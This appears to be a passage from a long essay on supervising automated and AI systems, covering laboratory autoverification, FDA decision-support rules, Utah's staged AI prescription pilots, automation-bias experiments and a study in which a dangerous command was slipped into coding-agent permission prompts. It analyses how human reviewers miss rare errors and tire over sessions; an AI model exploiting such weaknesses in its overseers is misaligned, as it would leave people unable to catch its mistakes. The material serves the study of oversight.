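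Invented cases are easy to create and let a laboratory test situations it might wait years to see, but they can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to simulate. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, argue that some faults appear only in real use. When staff at their Chinese laboratory group checked 833 rules against real reports, 51 failed and had to be deleted. Human error caused nearly two thirds of the failures. In one example, someone had typed letters in the wrong case, so the warning never appeared.

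Çinpolat's laboratory ran a trial of about six months, covering around 1.3 million results, in which specialists kept reviewing results as usual while a separate column showed what the software would have done. The specialists noticed that unstable voltage and changes in the conductivity of the water supply were slightly shifting some electrolyte results, such as potassium, and that the software was still passing them. The release limits had included a margin for measurement error on either side of the normal range. The laboratory removed that margin, so potassium must now fall within the normal range for the software to release it. Çinpolat did not compare the two sets of decisions for every sample, so the trial did not show how often the software would have released a result wrongly.

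Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined these methods in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*. After testing the software on 503 simulated cases, they ran a five-day trial in which it passed 76.8% of 5,913 specimens. Senior technologists checked 151 of the 4,540 specimens that passed and found no errors. They also checked one in ten of the specimens that the software held and found no needless holds.

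Over the next three months of routine use, 75.2% of specimens passed. This time the team checked 381 held specimens and found that 36, or 9.4%, had failed only because a value fell outside the release limits. They judged some limits too strict and loosened them. The pass rate rose to 77.8%, and the median time to a result fell from 122.1 to 88.6 minutes.

Surprisingly, the trial found no needless holds. If 9.4% of holds had been needless during the trial too, the chance of finding none in a sample of about 137 would have been less than one in 500,000. Perhaps the technologists first checked whether the software applied its limits correctly, and only later whether the limits made sense. A laboratory that samples decisions should tell its reviewers which of the two to check.

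### What 151 clean results can show

A clean sample is reassuring, but it leaves room for more errors than people tend to expect. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen results contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 151 thyroid results, it gives 3/151, or about 2%. The sample is compatible with as many as 90 wrong releases among the 4,540 in the trial. The same rate would mean about 860 among the 43,224 specimens released over the following three months. The true numbers may well be far lower, but a sample of 151 is too small to show that. To support an error rate as low as the 0.02% that Miler and colleagues found, a laboratory would need to check about 15,000 results and find no errors.

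The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. A reviewer who catches only half of them sees errors at a rate of p/2, so the upper limit doubles to about 4%. Checking more results makes up for this only if the reviewer's catch rate doesn't fall as the workload grows.

Jin and colleagues' software required a minimum sample before it released reports automatically. For a hepatitis B test, staff first had to approve 3,000 reports without finding a fault in the rules, which by the rule of three puts the error rate below about 0.1%. If staff corrected a report because a rule was wrong or missing, automatic release stopped and the count went back to zero. The 0.1% is slightly optimistic, because a laboratory that keeps restarting the count could eventually reach 3,000 by luck, although fixing the rules each time makes this less likely. Jin and colleagues also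 say the software released more than 3.5 million reports automatically without a clinical complaint, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because a doctor who receives a wrong but plausible result has no reason to complain.

### Testing again after a change

Each of these tests covers only the system as it was at the time. When the Mayo Clinic's laboratory replaced its instruments, it kept rules that had worked for years. One of the new instruments sent a different message when it found burst red cells, and nobody had updated the middleware to recognise it. For three lab tests, the software released results it should have held, and this continued until a technologist noticed. Block said that the laboratory had not run enough real samples through the whole system, which would have exposed the problem, while simulating the old message would not have.

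Standards bodies require repeat testing for this reason. PJLA's *ISO/IEC 15189:2022 Working Document* (2023) is an accreditation body's checklist for the international standard on medical laboratories. It checks that a laboratory validates its release criteria before use, reviews them regularly and verifies them after any change that could affect them. The laboratory must also be able to suspend automatic release quickly. In the United States, Goodman and Sarewitz (2021), in *2021 CAP Accreditation Checklists Update*, explain a College of American Pathologists requirement to keep a current record of the release rules.

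Rimac and colleagues recommend a check at least once a year even if nothing has changed. Under a Chinese standard cited by Jin and colleagues, initial validation should last at least three months, cover at least 50,000 reports, or both. Its yearly check should last ten working days, cover 5,000 reports, or both.

### Which research tasks could use similar rules

Autoverification works because laboratories know what many errors look like, most results fall within a stable range, and analysers report many of their own faults. Some of the work of research agents is similar. An agent that processes data from the same instrument every night with the same method builds up a history of normal results. Software could release the agent's routine output and hold a run if the instrument reports a fault, a value falls outside the usual range, or two related measurements disagree. As in a hospital, someone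 would have to retest those rules after a new model or instrument arrived.

Rules can also check parts of other research, even when the question is new. In the political scientist's study of immigration and welfare, software could hold the report if it contained an estimate that no logged code had produced, or if respondents had disappeared between two steps without explanation. Arithmetic can reveal errors too. If 20 people give whole-number answers, their average has to be a multiple of 0.05, so an average of 3.47 must be wrong. Mathematical proofs suit automatic checking even better, if the checker works. The faulty certificate checker in Gusev and Bernal Neira's project had the same effect as the outdated rule at the Mayo Clinic.

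Rules are much less useful when an agent chooses a hypothesis, selects one of a hundred defensible models or interprets the result, because a biased choice may not show in the report. Scientists also often have no reliable expected range for a result, because they don't yet know the answer to their question. They could take a range from earlier studies, but the software would then hold surprising discoveries for review and release errors that happened to agree with the literature.

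An analyser has separate means of detecting problems such as a clot or a short sample. For an agent's code, crashes and warnings from statistical software are a rough equivalent, as long as the agent can't hide them. But a language model's stated confidence in its interpretation comes from the same system that may have made the mistake.

Research also produces far fewer comparable cases. If experts at the political scientist's institute read the full traces of all 200 of its analyses and found no serious flaws, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three. This bound assumes that the experts miss nothing and that the next analyses resemble the first 200. The second assumption is hard to defend if each analysis addresses a different question.

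An institute could still release parts of a project automatically, much as the Mayo Clinic holds a doubtful potassium result and releases the others. But the parts of a research project depend on each other more than the results of a blood panel do. The software might reasonably release a table of respondents' ages while a person checks the choice of model, but it would have to hold the conclusion, which depends on that choice.

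## Clinical decision support: advice that can be checked and review that loosens in stages

Clinical decision support is software that gives advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis or a suitable dose. This advice resembles a research agent's output more than a potassium result does, because it combines many facts into a recommendation and often there is no normal range to compare it with. In the United States, federal scrutiny of such software depends partly on whether a doctor can check the advice. Utah is testing a different approach, in which doctors check every decision at first and fewer as evidence builds up.

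### Levels of autonomy in medical AI

In *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, Bitterman, Aerts and Mak (2020) proposed a five-level scale based on risk because nobody had defined in any detail how autonomous a medical system was meant to be. Software for reading mammograms can illustrate the levels.

| Level | What the software does | What clinicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highlights suspicious areas | Interpret the image and decide |
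| 2 | Gives a risk score | Interpret the score and decide |
| 3 | Recommends a biopsy | Stay available as backup |
| 4 | Recommends a biopsy, for the patients and clinics it was designed for | Provide no backup |
| 5 | Recommends a biopsy for any patient, in any clinic | Provide no backup |

Levels 4 and 5 give the software the same power to decide. The risk is higher at Level 5 because software that works well in one screening programme may do badly with patients or scanners that its developers never tested it on.

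Macquarie University's *AI will enhance healthcare, but caution is needed* describes Australian research, led by David Lyell, that sorted medical devices into three classes. An assistive device does work that overlaps with the clinician's, such as marking possible tumours on a scan that a radiologist also reads. An "autonomous information" device supplies information the clinician would not work out again, such as a measurement of blood flow, but leaves the decision to the clinician. An "autonomous decision" device decides, for example, that a patient needs to see an eye specialist.

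Under this division, a person can make every decision and still depend on unchecked work. A cardiologist may choose the treatment using a measurement that nobody has repeated. The political scientist is in the same position if she picks the final model but her agent cleaned the data.

The evidence developers need also changes with the level. For a Level 2 risk score, they have to test doctors and software together, since an accurate score can still mislead a doctor who misreads it. For Level 4 software, they have to show that it performs well alone and recognises cases it should not handle.

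How a system learns also affects what evidence developers can gather about it. If it learned from cases that experts had labelled, developers can test it on other cases with known answers. Testing is harder with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions lead to good results. Such a system may recommend a treatment that the patient's doctors never tried, and old records can't show what would have happened. Developers then have to rely on simulations and statistical estimates, or run a cautious trial in which doctors stay in charge.

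### When a doctor can check the advice

In the United States, software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress excluded some of this software from that category in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA's final guidance from January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion.

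Software has to meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline. Its recommendations must go to a health professional rather than directly to patients. The professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

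Dosing apixaban, a blood thinner, illustrates this fourth criterion. For many patients with an irregular heartbeat, the usual dose is 5 milligrams twice a day. It falls to 2.5 milligrams twice a day for those who meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kilograms or less, and having a creatinine level of at least 1.5 milligrams per decilitre. If software recommends the lower dose for an 82-year-old woman who weighs 57 kilograms, and shows the doctor the rule and both facts, the doctor can check the advice in seconds. But if it shows only a 31% risk of bleeding, calculated from thousands of entries in her record, the doctor has nothing to check that number against.

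Both programs would be at Level 2 on Bitterman, Aerts and Mak's scale because the doctor decides in each case. Only the dosing rule would clearly meet the fourth criterion.

The FDA recommends that developers give clinicians several kinds of information:

| Information | What it helps the doctor judge |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose, and its intended users and patients | Whether it suits this patient |
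| The inputs it needs, and the quality they must have | Whether the patient's record is good enough |
| A plain description of its method, the data behind it and its test results | How far to trust it, and for whom it works badly |
| The facts it used about this patient, and any that were missing or unusual | Whether this particular recommendation is sound |

Most of this describes the software in general. To find a mistake in one recommendation, a doctor mainly needs the facts about the patient. If the screen shows 57 kilograms and the patient plainly weighs much more, the doctor will probably notice the error, which a page about the training data would not reveal.

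The FDA considers that software for time-critical decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because doctors don't have time to read the information it provides. An alarm that predicts a life-threatening event within minutes could display all its reasoning, but the doctor would have to act before working through it.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself, also counts against software. The concern is greater when software gives one specific answer, because a doctor given a list of options at least has to compare them. The FDA's 2026 guidance is more lenient on this point than the 2022 version and accepts a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate.

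Meeting the criterion doesn't guarantee that a doctor will check anything, any more than an approver role on an autonomy scale does.

Even so, the criterion adds something the scales lack, because the scrutiny a system needs depends on whether anyone can check its output as well as on who makes the decision. A person who decides but can't check the advice provides little protection, so someone has to test the system beforehand. If software decides but leaves enough information for a later check, an institution can at least measure how often the software is wrong.

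The same applies to research agents. If the political scientist's agent recommends dropping 212 respondents and lists each of them with the reason, she can check the recommendation. But if it recommends one of a hundred models because it "best captures the relationship", she has no practical way to check that reason without the other ninety-nine results. She makes the final decision in both cases, so an autonomy level would not distinguish them.

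### Staged release in Utah's prescription pilots

Under staged release, reviewers check every case at first, then move to review after the fact, and then to sampling as evidence builds up. Utah uses this approach in pilots that let AI do work normally reserved for licensed prescribers. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive some rules for a company in return for safeguards and regular reports.

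The first pilot, run by the company Doctronic, went live in January 2026. It covers prescription renewals for about 190 drugs, including apixaban, but excludes controlled substances. Suppose a 74-year-old man has run out of apixaban. He verifies his identity online and photographs his pill bottle. The software compares the label with records from Surescripts, a pharmacy records network. He then answers questions about why he takes the drug, whether it is working, what else he takes, and any side effects or new illnesses. If everything fits the guidelines, the software recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. The man or his pharmacist can also request a physician.

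The second pilot, Nolla Health's, goes further in one respect, because its AI starts treatment. But the AI treats only acne and can choose only from a short list of topical drugs. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives Nolla's thresholds. Doctronic's are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title.

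| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each decision before it takes effect | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A physician reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

The reviewer's power to protect patients shrinks with each stage. In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, the physician still sees every mistake but may find it after the patient has taken the drug. Once sampling starts, most mistakes reach patients without any physician seeing them, and the reviews mainly show whether the system is getting worse.

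A mistake with an acne cream will usually do less harm than a mistake with a blood thinner, so Utah can tolerate a higher error rate for acne creams. This helps justify Nolla's smaller review thresholds, but neither set of thresholds comes with a calculation linking the number of reviews to an acceptable risk.

Published accounts of Doctronic's review thresholds conflict. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the 10% sampling starts in phase two. Under the signed agreement, the threshold is 250 patients overall, and physicians review every decision through phase two, with sampling starting in phase three.

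Doctronic's drug list has at least nine classes, so requiring 250 renewals in each would mean at least 2,250 reviews before the software could send a prescription straight to a pharmacy. If the requirement were 250 patients overall, physicians might see very few cases involving the riskier drugs. If 2% of those patients asked for blood thinners, physicians would review about five such cases, and finding no errors in five cases is compatible with an error rate as high as 45%. Utah may be using the stricter, per-class count in practice, since a spokesperson for its commerce department has described it that way, and the agreement allows the director of the AI office to change the plan in writing.

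### The first five months

In the pilot's first five months, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to the trade publication TechTarget. The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

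For every 100 requests, the software recommended about 72 renewals, and the first physician questioned six or seven of them. The software escalated the other 28, about nine of them unnecessarily. The physician and the software agreed on what to do in about 85 of the 100 cases.

An unnecessary escalation takes up a physician's time and delays the patient, while an unjustified renewal could cause harm. State officials welcomed the software's caution and said they were in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Each adjustment would make the earlier reviews weaker evidence, because they assessed a different version of the software. Doctronic's review plan doesn't restart the count after a correction, unlike Jin and colleagues' software for hepatitis B tests.

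The agreement also sets no thresholds for moving to the next phase. Doctronic must report how often the software recommends renewal, how often physicians agree and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. But the state has to judge whether 91% is acceptable after seeing it, when the company and perhaps the state itself would like the pilot to progress. It would be harder to relax a threshold set in advance.

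Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. This could mean that the state was being careful, that fewer than 250 patients had signed up, or that officials were counting by drug class.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside team that attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have solid evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

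### The medical board's objections

Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the programme only after the launch. It also argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because someone has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the treatment still works. Otherwise, it warned, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

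The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so care already met the usual standard. Medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before each new phase.

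This was a reasonable defence of phase one, but the board was mostly worried about what happens when a physician no longer approves each renewal. The American College of Physicians addressed that question more directly, urging the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed they were safe and effective.

The state's best argument is that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with limited attention to recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills of many drugs without reaching the prescriber. Compared with a tired doctor clearing a queue, a system that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement.

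In the memo, officials also acknowledged that Doctronic's software lacks some relevant patient information. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient has collected, while a full health record may also show falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. Officials conceded that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. They still recommended against requiring access to health records. More than a fifth of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and a requirement could exclude the people who would benefit most.

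Instead, officials proposed that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note the reason if they refuse. They also proposed tighter rules for risky drugs. The man renewing apixaban would first answer questions about bleeding, other medicines and planned operations, and any worrying answer would send his case to a physician. His first refill would last only 30 days, and he would have to see a physician at about day 90. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, would come off the list. These proposals would vary review by drug, while the three phases loosen it for all drugs together.

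### What 250 clean reviews can show

Suppose physicians review the first 250 patients and find no harmful errors. A common fault would almost certainly have appeared by then. If the software missed something important in one patient in 20, the chance of 250 clean cases would be about three in a million. Phase one is therefore a good test for obvious problems, such as a drug interaction that the software always overlooks.

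Reviewing 250 cases is a poor test for rare harmful errors. Even if reviewers find none, the true rate could be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%, by the rule of three. The table shows how likely physicians are to see no harmful errors at different true rates. It assumes one decision per patient and reviewers who notice every error.

| True rate of harmful errors | 100 patients (Nolla, first stage) | 250 patients (Doctronic, phase one) | 500 patients (Nolla, first two stages) | 1,250 patients (Doctronic, phases one and two) |
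|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 8% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 78% | 61% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 88% |

If one renewal in 1,000 were harmful, Doctronic would have a 78% chance of finishing phase one without a harmful renewal. After both phases, with 1,250 patients, the chance would still be 29%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without harm. A rate of one in 1,000 might be tolerable if the harm were a rash but would be alarming if it were internal bleeding.

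Sampling in phase three would reveal more, but slowly. Suppose Doctronic renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 was harmful, an average of ten a month. A 5% sample would have a 39% chance of including at least one harmful renewal, and a 10% sample would have a 63% chance. In a typical month, physicians would see one or none, and the other nine or ten would go unreviewed. Physicians could improve the odds by sampling more heavily from blood thinners and other drugs where mistakes are serious.

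The numbers also apply to later patients only if they resemble the first ones. Early users of an online service may be healthier or more confident with technology than later ones, and the company hopes to add new drugs. For research agents, whose tasks vary more, a change of subject, dataset or model would be a reason to return to full review, at least for a while.

### What agreement with a physician measures

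Doctronic's 91% is the rate at which physicians endorsed the software's recommendations. For several reasons, this could differ from how often the recommendations were right.

The physicians who produced the first results worked with Doctronic, which chooses the reviewers and benefits when they agree with the AI. That doesn't mean they were dishonest. They may also have less to lose by approving too readily, because the agreement protects clinicians from some disciplinary action, though not from patient lawsuits, if their only role is to be the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. It's unclear whether this protection covers the phase-one reviewers.

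Reviewers also judged each renewal from the information that the software had gathered. If the man taking apixaban forgot to mention a stomach ulcer and the software didn't ask about one, the physician would see no problem and make the same mistake as the software by approving the renewal. The FDA's fourth criterion has a similar weakness, since a doctor who can follow the software's reasoning may still have no way to find a fact that it didn't display.

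One published figure makes the software look better than it should: in 97% of recommended renewals, at least one physician reviewer thought the renewal was appropriate. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first had questioned the renewal, so the second review could only raise the figure. Second reviewers would probably have questioned some of the renewals that the first physician accepted.

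The second opinions do show how much physicians differ. They supported the software in about two thirds of the disputed cases (6 of the 9 percentage points). State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, describes the result more favourably, saying that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the software behaves like a typical physician in the program. It doesn't show that either is correct, because the software would be counted as successful even if it made the same mistake as most physicians.

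An earlier study by Doctronic's own staff compared the company's AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations and found that their leading diagnoses matched in 81%. Experts who reviewed the mismatches preferred the AI's answer in 36.1% of them, so some disagreements counted against the AI when it had done better. The study also tested diagnosis, which is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on apixaban. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the launch. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), he objects to letting companies set their own benchmarks and study performance after deployment. He also argues that Doctronic's software meets the FDA's definition of a medical device, while the company and the state regard prescribing as medical practice, which states regulate.

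The state has since started an independent evaluation. A stronger test would have outside physicians decide from the patient's full health record, without seeing the software's recommendation. This would remove the financial interest, reduce the influence of the software's answer, and reveal facts the software had failed to collect. It would cost more per case than having physicians read the software's summary, so it would have to be limited to a sample of cases.

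Patients' health would be an even better measure. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but a patient who starts bleeding will probably go to a hospital, and the hospital may never contact Doctronic. The state could find more of these cases by linking the pilot's renewals to hospital records. The political scientist's institute has no patients to follow, but it could ask a second analyst to work from the raw data without seeing the agent's answer, and then investigate any difference between their answers.

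## How people behave when they supervise automation

The calculations for Utah's prescription pilots assumed that physicians would notice every error. Experiments on people who supervise machines give little reason to expect this. They suggest that people are worst at noticing errors when errors are rare, as they are in a good research agent's work.

### Why rare errors get the least scrutiny

Suppose the political scientist has checked her agent's data cleaning on 40 projects and found nothing wrong. On the 41st, she also has a grant application due. Only she can write the application, and the cleaning has always been fine, so she skips the check. If the agent makes its first serious mistake that day, nobody will catch it.

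Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on automation complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that it occurs when people handle several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. It affects both experts and beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it.

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow bad advice. The political scientist makes an error of omission if 212 respondents are lost during cleaning and she doesn't notice because the agent doesn't report it. If the agent recommends dropping them for a poor reason and she agrees, the error is one of commission. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions don't prevent this bias and that it affects teams as well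 as individuals. A second reviewer may therefore add less protection than an independent check would.

Shifting attention away from a reliable system is often sensible, though. Checking a step saves time on average only if

p × c × L > k

where p is the chance that the step contains an error, c is the chance that the check finds it, L is the time lost if the error gets through, and k is the time the check takes. Say the agent gets one cleaning step in 100 wrong, the political scientist would find half of those errors, and each one costs ten hours of rework. A check then saves three minutes on average, so a five-minute check isn't worth making. If an error would lead to a retraction and cost 200 hours, the same check saves an hour on average, and skipping it would be complacent.

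But the political scientist can only estimate p from the errors she has noticed, so each error she misses makes the agent look more reliable than it is. That gives her a reason to check less, which lowers c and makes the agent look more reliable still.

A more accurate agent doesn't necessarily reduce the number of flawed analyses that get past review, because reviewers may relax as the agent improves. If an agent makes serious errors in 10% of its analyses and reviewers catch 80% of those, two flawed analyses in every 100 get through. If a newer version makes serious errors in only 3%, but reviewers now catch only 20% of those, 2.4 in every 100 get through.

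In laboratory experiments, people whose automation does more of the task usually perform better while it works and worse when it breaks down and they have to take over. Human-factors researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. The losses seem to grow sharply once the system chooses an action as well as analysing the information, though only a few experiments have compared the two kinds of system. Making the choice themselves may keep people familiar with the situation. The political scientist will learn which countries drive the result if she chooses the model herself from a hundred estimates her agent has tabulated. If the agent picks the model, she won't learn this and will be less able to notice a bad pick.

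The experiments mostly measured how people coped after the automation failed completely. Such a failure is hard to miss, whereas a flawed analysis may look exactly like a sound one. Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt autonomy scales, also doubt this evidence, even with 18 experiments pooled, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Driving studies also give the theory only mixed support. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often when partial automation was on, but that the literature as a whole did not agree on how automation affects drivers' attention or workload.

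### Doctors with wrong advice in front of them

Medicine has some of the most direct evidence on how experts handle wrong advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose whether to consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o alongside their usual references.

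Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group had received the errors scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
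|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect, because three of the six cases in the flawed group came with good advice. If the physicians did as well as the other group on those three, the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed advice. Their rate of correct top diagnoses on the flawed cases would then be about 62%, or 29 points below the group with unaltered advice. The drop was probably larger among those who used the advice, since only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

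Still, at 62%, the physicians often got the diagnosis right despite the bad advice. The trial also had no group working without AI. A physician who ignored the model would lose the benefit of its correct answers, so part of the gap could reflect missing help. Other research suggests that missing help doesn't explain the whole gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy well below the level people reached unaided. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely.

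Physicians in the Pakistani trial were given errors in half of their cases, which should have made them suspicious fairly quickly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment that came closer to how trust develops in practice. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

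| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The study used no real AI product, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate, so the percentages don't apply to a working clinic.

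Staged release can produce a similar opening run of correct answers. A physician who has approved 250 sound renewals in a row has had many more chances to learn to trust the software than these radiologists had. If reviewers began to catch only a quarter of harmful errors, the 1.2% upper limit from 250 clean reviews would rise to 4.8%. Later samples would have the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree.

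People can also trust machines too little. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, a tendency to override automated advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Highly trained experts, including physicians, show it most strongly. This is compatible with the findings on automation bias, because a reviewer can reject a lot of good advice and still accept the bad advice that matters. Reviewers protect patients by telling good advice from bad. Telling them to be more sceptical may only make them reject more of everything, which would slow the work and add to the temptation to stop checking.

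### Whether the AI's answer comes first

One way to help people tell good advice from bad is to have them form their own view before they see the advice. Orson Xu and colleagues tested the effect of order in a study of AI advice on skin conditions, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The nearly 800 participants ranged from members of the public to primary care physicians. People who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics. Even physicians did this, and the effect was particularly strong when the recommendation came with a written explanation from a language model.

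Among the public, explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady overall, even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. It is unclear why these physicians resisted bad advice better than those in the Pakistani trial. The tasks differed, and the physicians' experience may have too.

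In Xu's interpretation, an expert can test an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced person may count the explanation itself as evidence. Research agents make such testing harder even for experts, because much of the agents' work concerns questions nobody has answered. The political scientist knows a lot about welfare attitudes, but she doesn't know the effect she asked the agent to estimate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more to an AI's output as it becomes harder to verify independently.

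Hiding the answer until the reviewer has committed to their own takes time, so researchers have looked for quicker methods. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a randomised trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, registered in 2026 with a planned enrolment of 50. Physicians diagnose cases with help from ChatGPT-5.1, and some of the advice is wrong. The trial tests a two-part nudge that anchors physicians' expectations to the model's general accuracy and colour-codes the advice in each case to show how confident they should be in it.

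The colours address the attention problem by marking the few cases that deserve a careful look. They can only help if wrong answers tend to get the low-confidence colour. A wrong answer given with high confidence would get a reassuring colour, and physicians might check it less than they would have without the signal. The design tests the general figure and the colours together, so even a clear benefit wouldn't show which of them produced it.

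As a simple precaution against the order effect, the political scientist could write down which model she would choose, and roughly what estimate she expects, before opening the agent's report. She could then compare the agent's result with her own expectations instead of relying only on the agent's reasoning, though this wouldn't tell her whether the agent was right.

### What people approve in coding sessions

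Coding agents provide far more data on everyday supervision than medical trials do. Claude Code has traditionally required the user's permission before running a command, and it can present a plan for the user to approve. Users accept 97% of the permission requests but reject 39% of the plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published these figures to explain why an automated check would replace most of the permission requests, so it had an interest in showing that the requests worked badly.

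A 97% approval rate could come from careful users or careless ones. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer might reject all ten, along with 20 harmless requests, while a careless reviewer might reject one dangerous request and 29 harmless ones. Both would have approved 97% of the requests, but the careless reviewer would have let nine dangerous ones through.

The contrast with plans is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a plan covers a whole job while a permission request covers one command. If users rejected each command 3% of the time, independently of the others, a job with 16 commands would have a 39% chance of at least one rejection. Users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want. They may well look harder at plans, which give them a real choice, but a higher rejection rate per item isn't enough to prove it.

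To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

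The attention account predicts the decline over a session, which also fits the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The overall figure may understate how well people would protect their own work. These testers were in an environment built for the study, where they would lose nothing if a file was destroyed, and some may have reasoned that nothing there could do real damage. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

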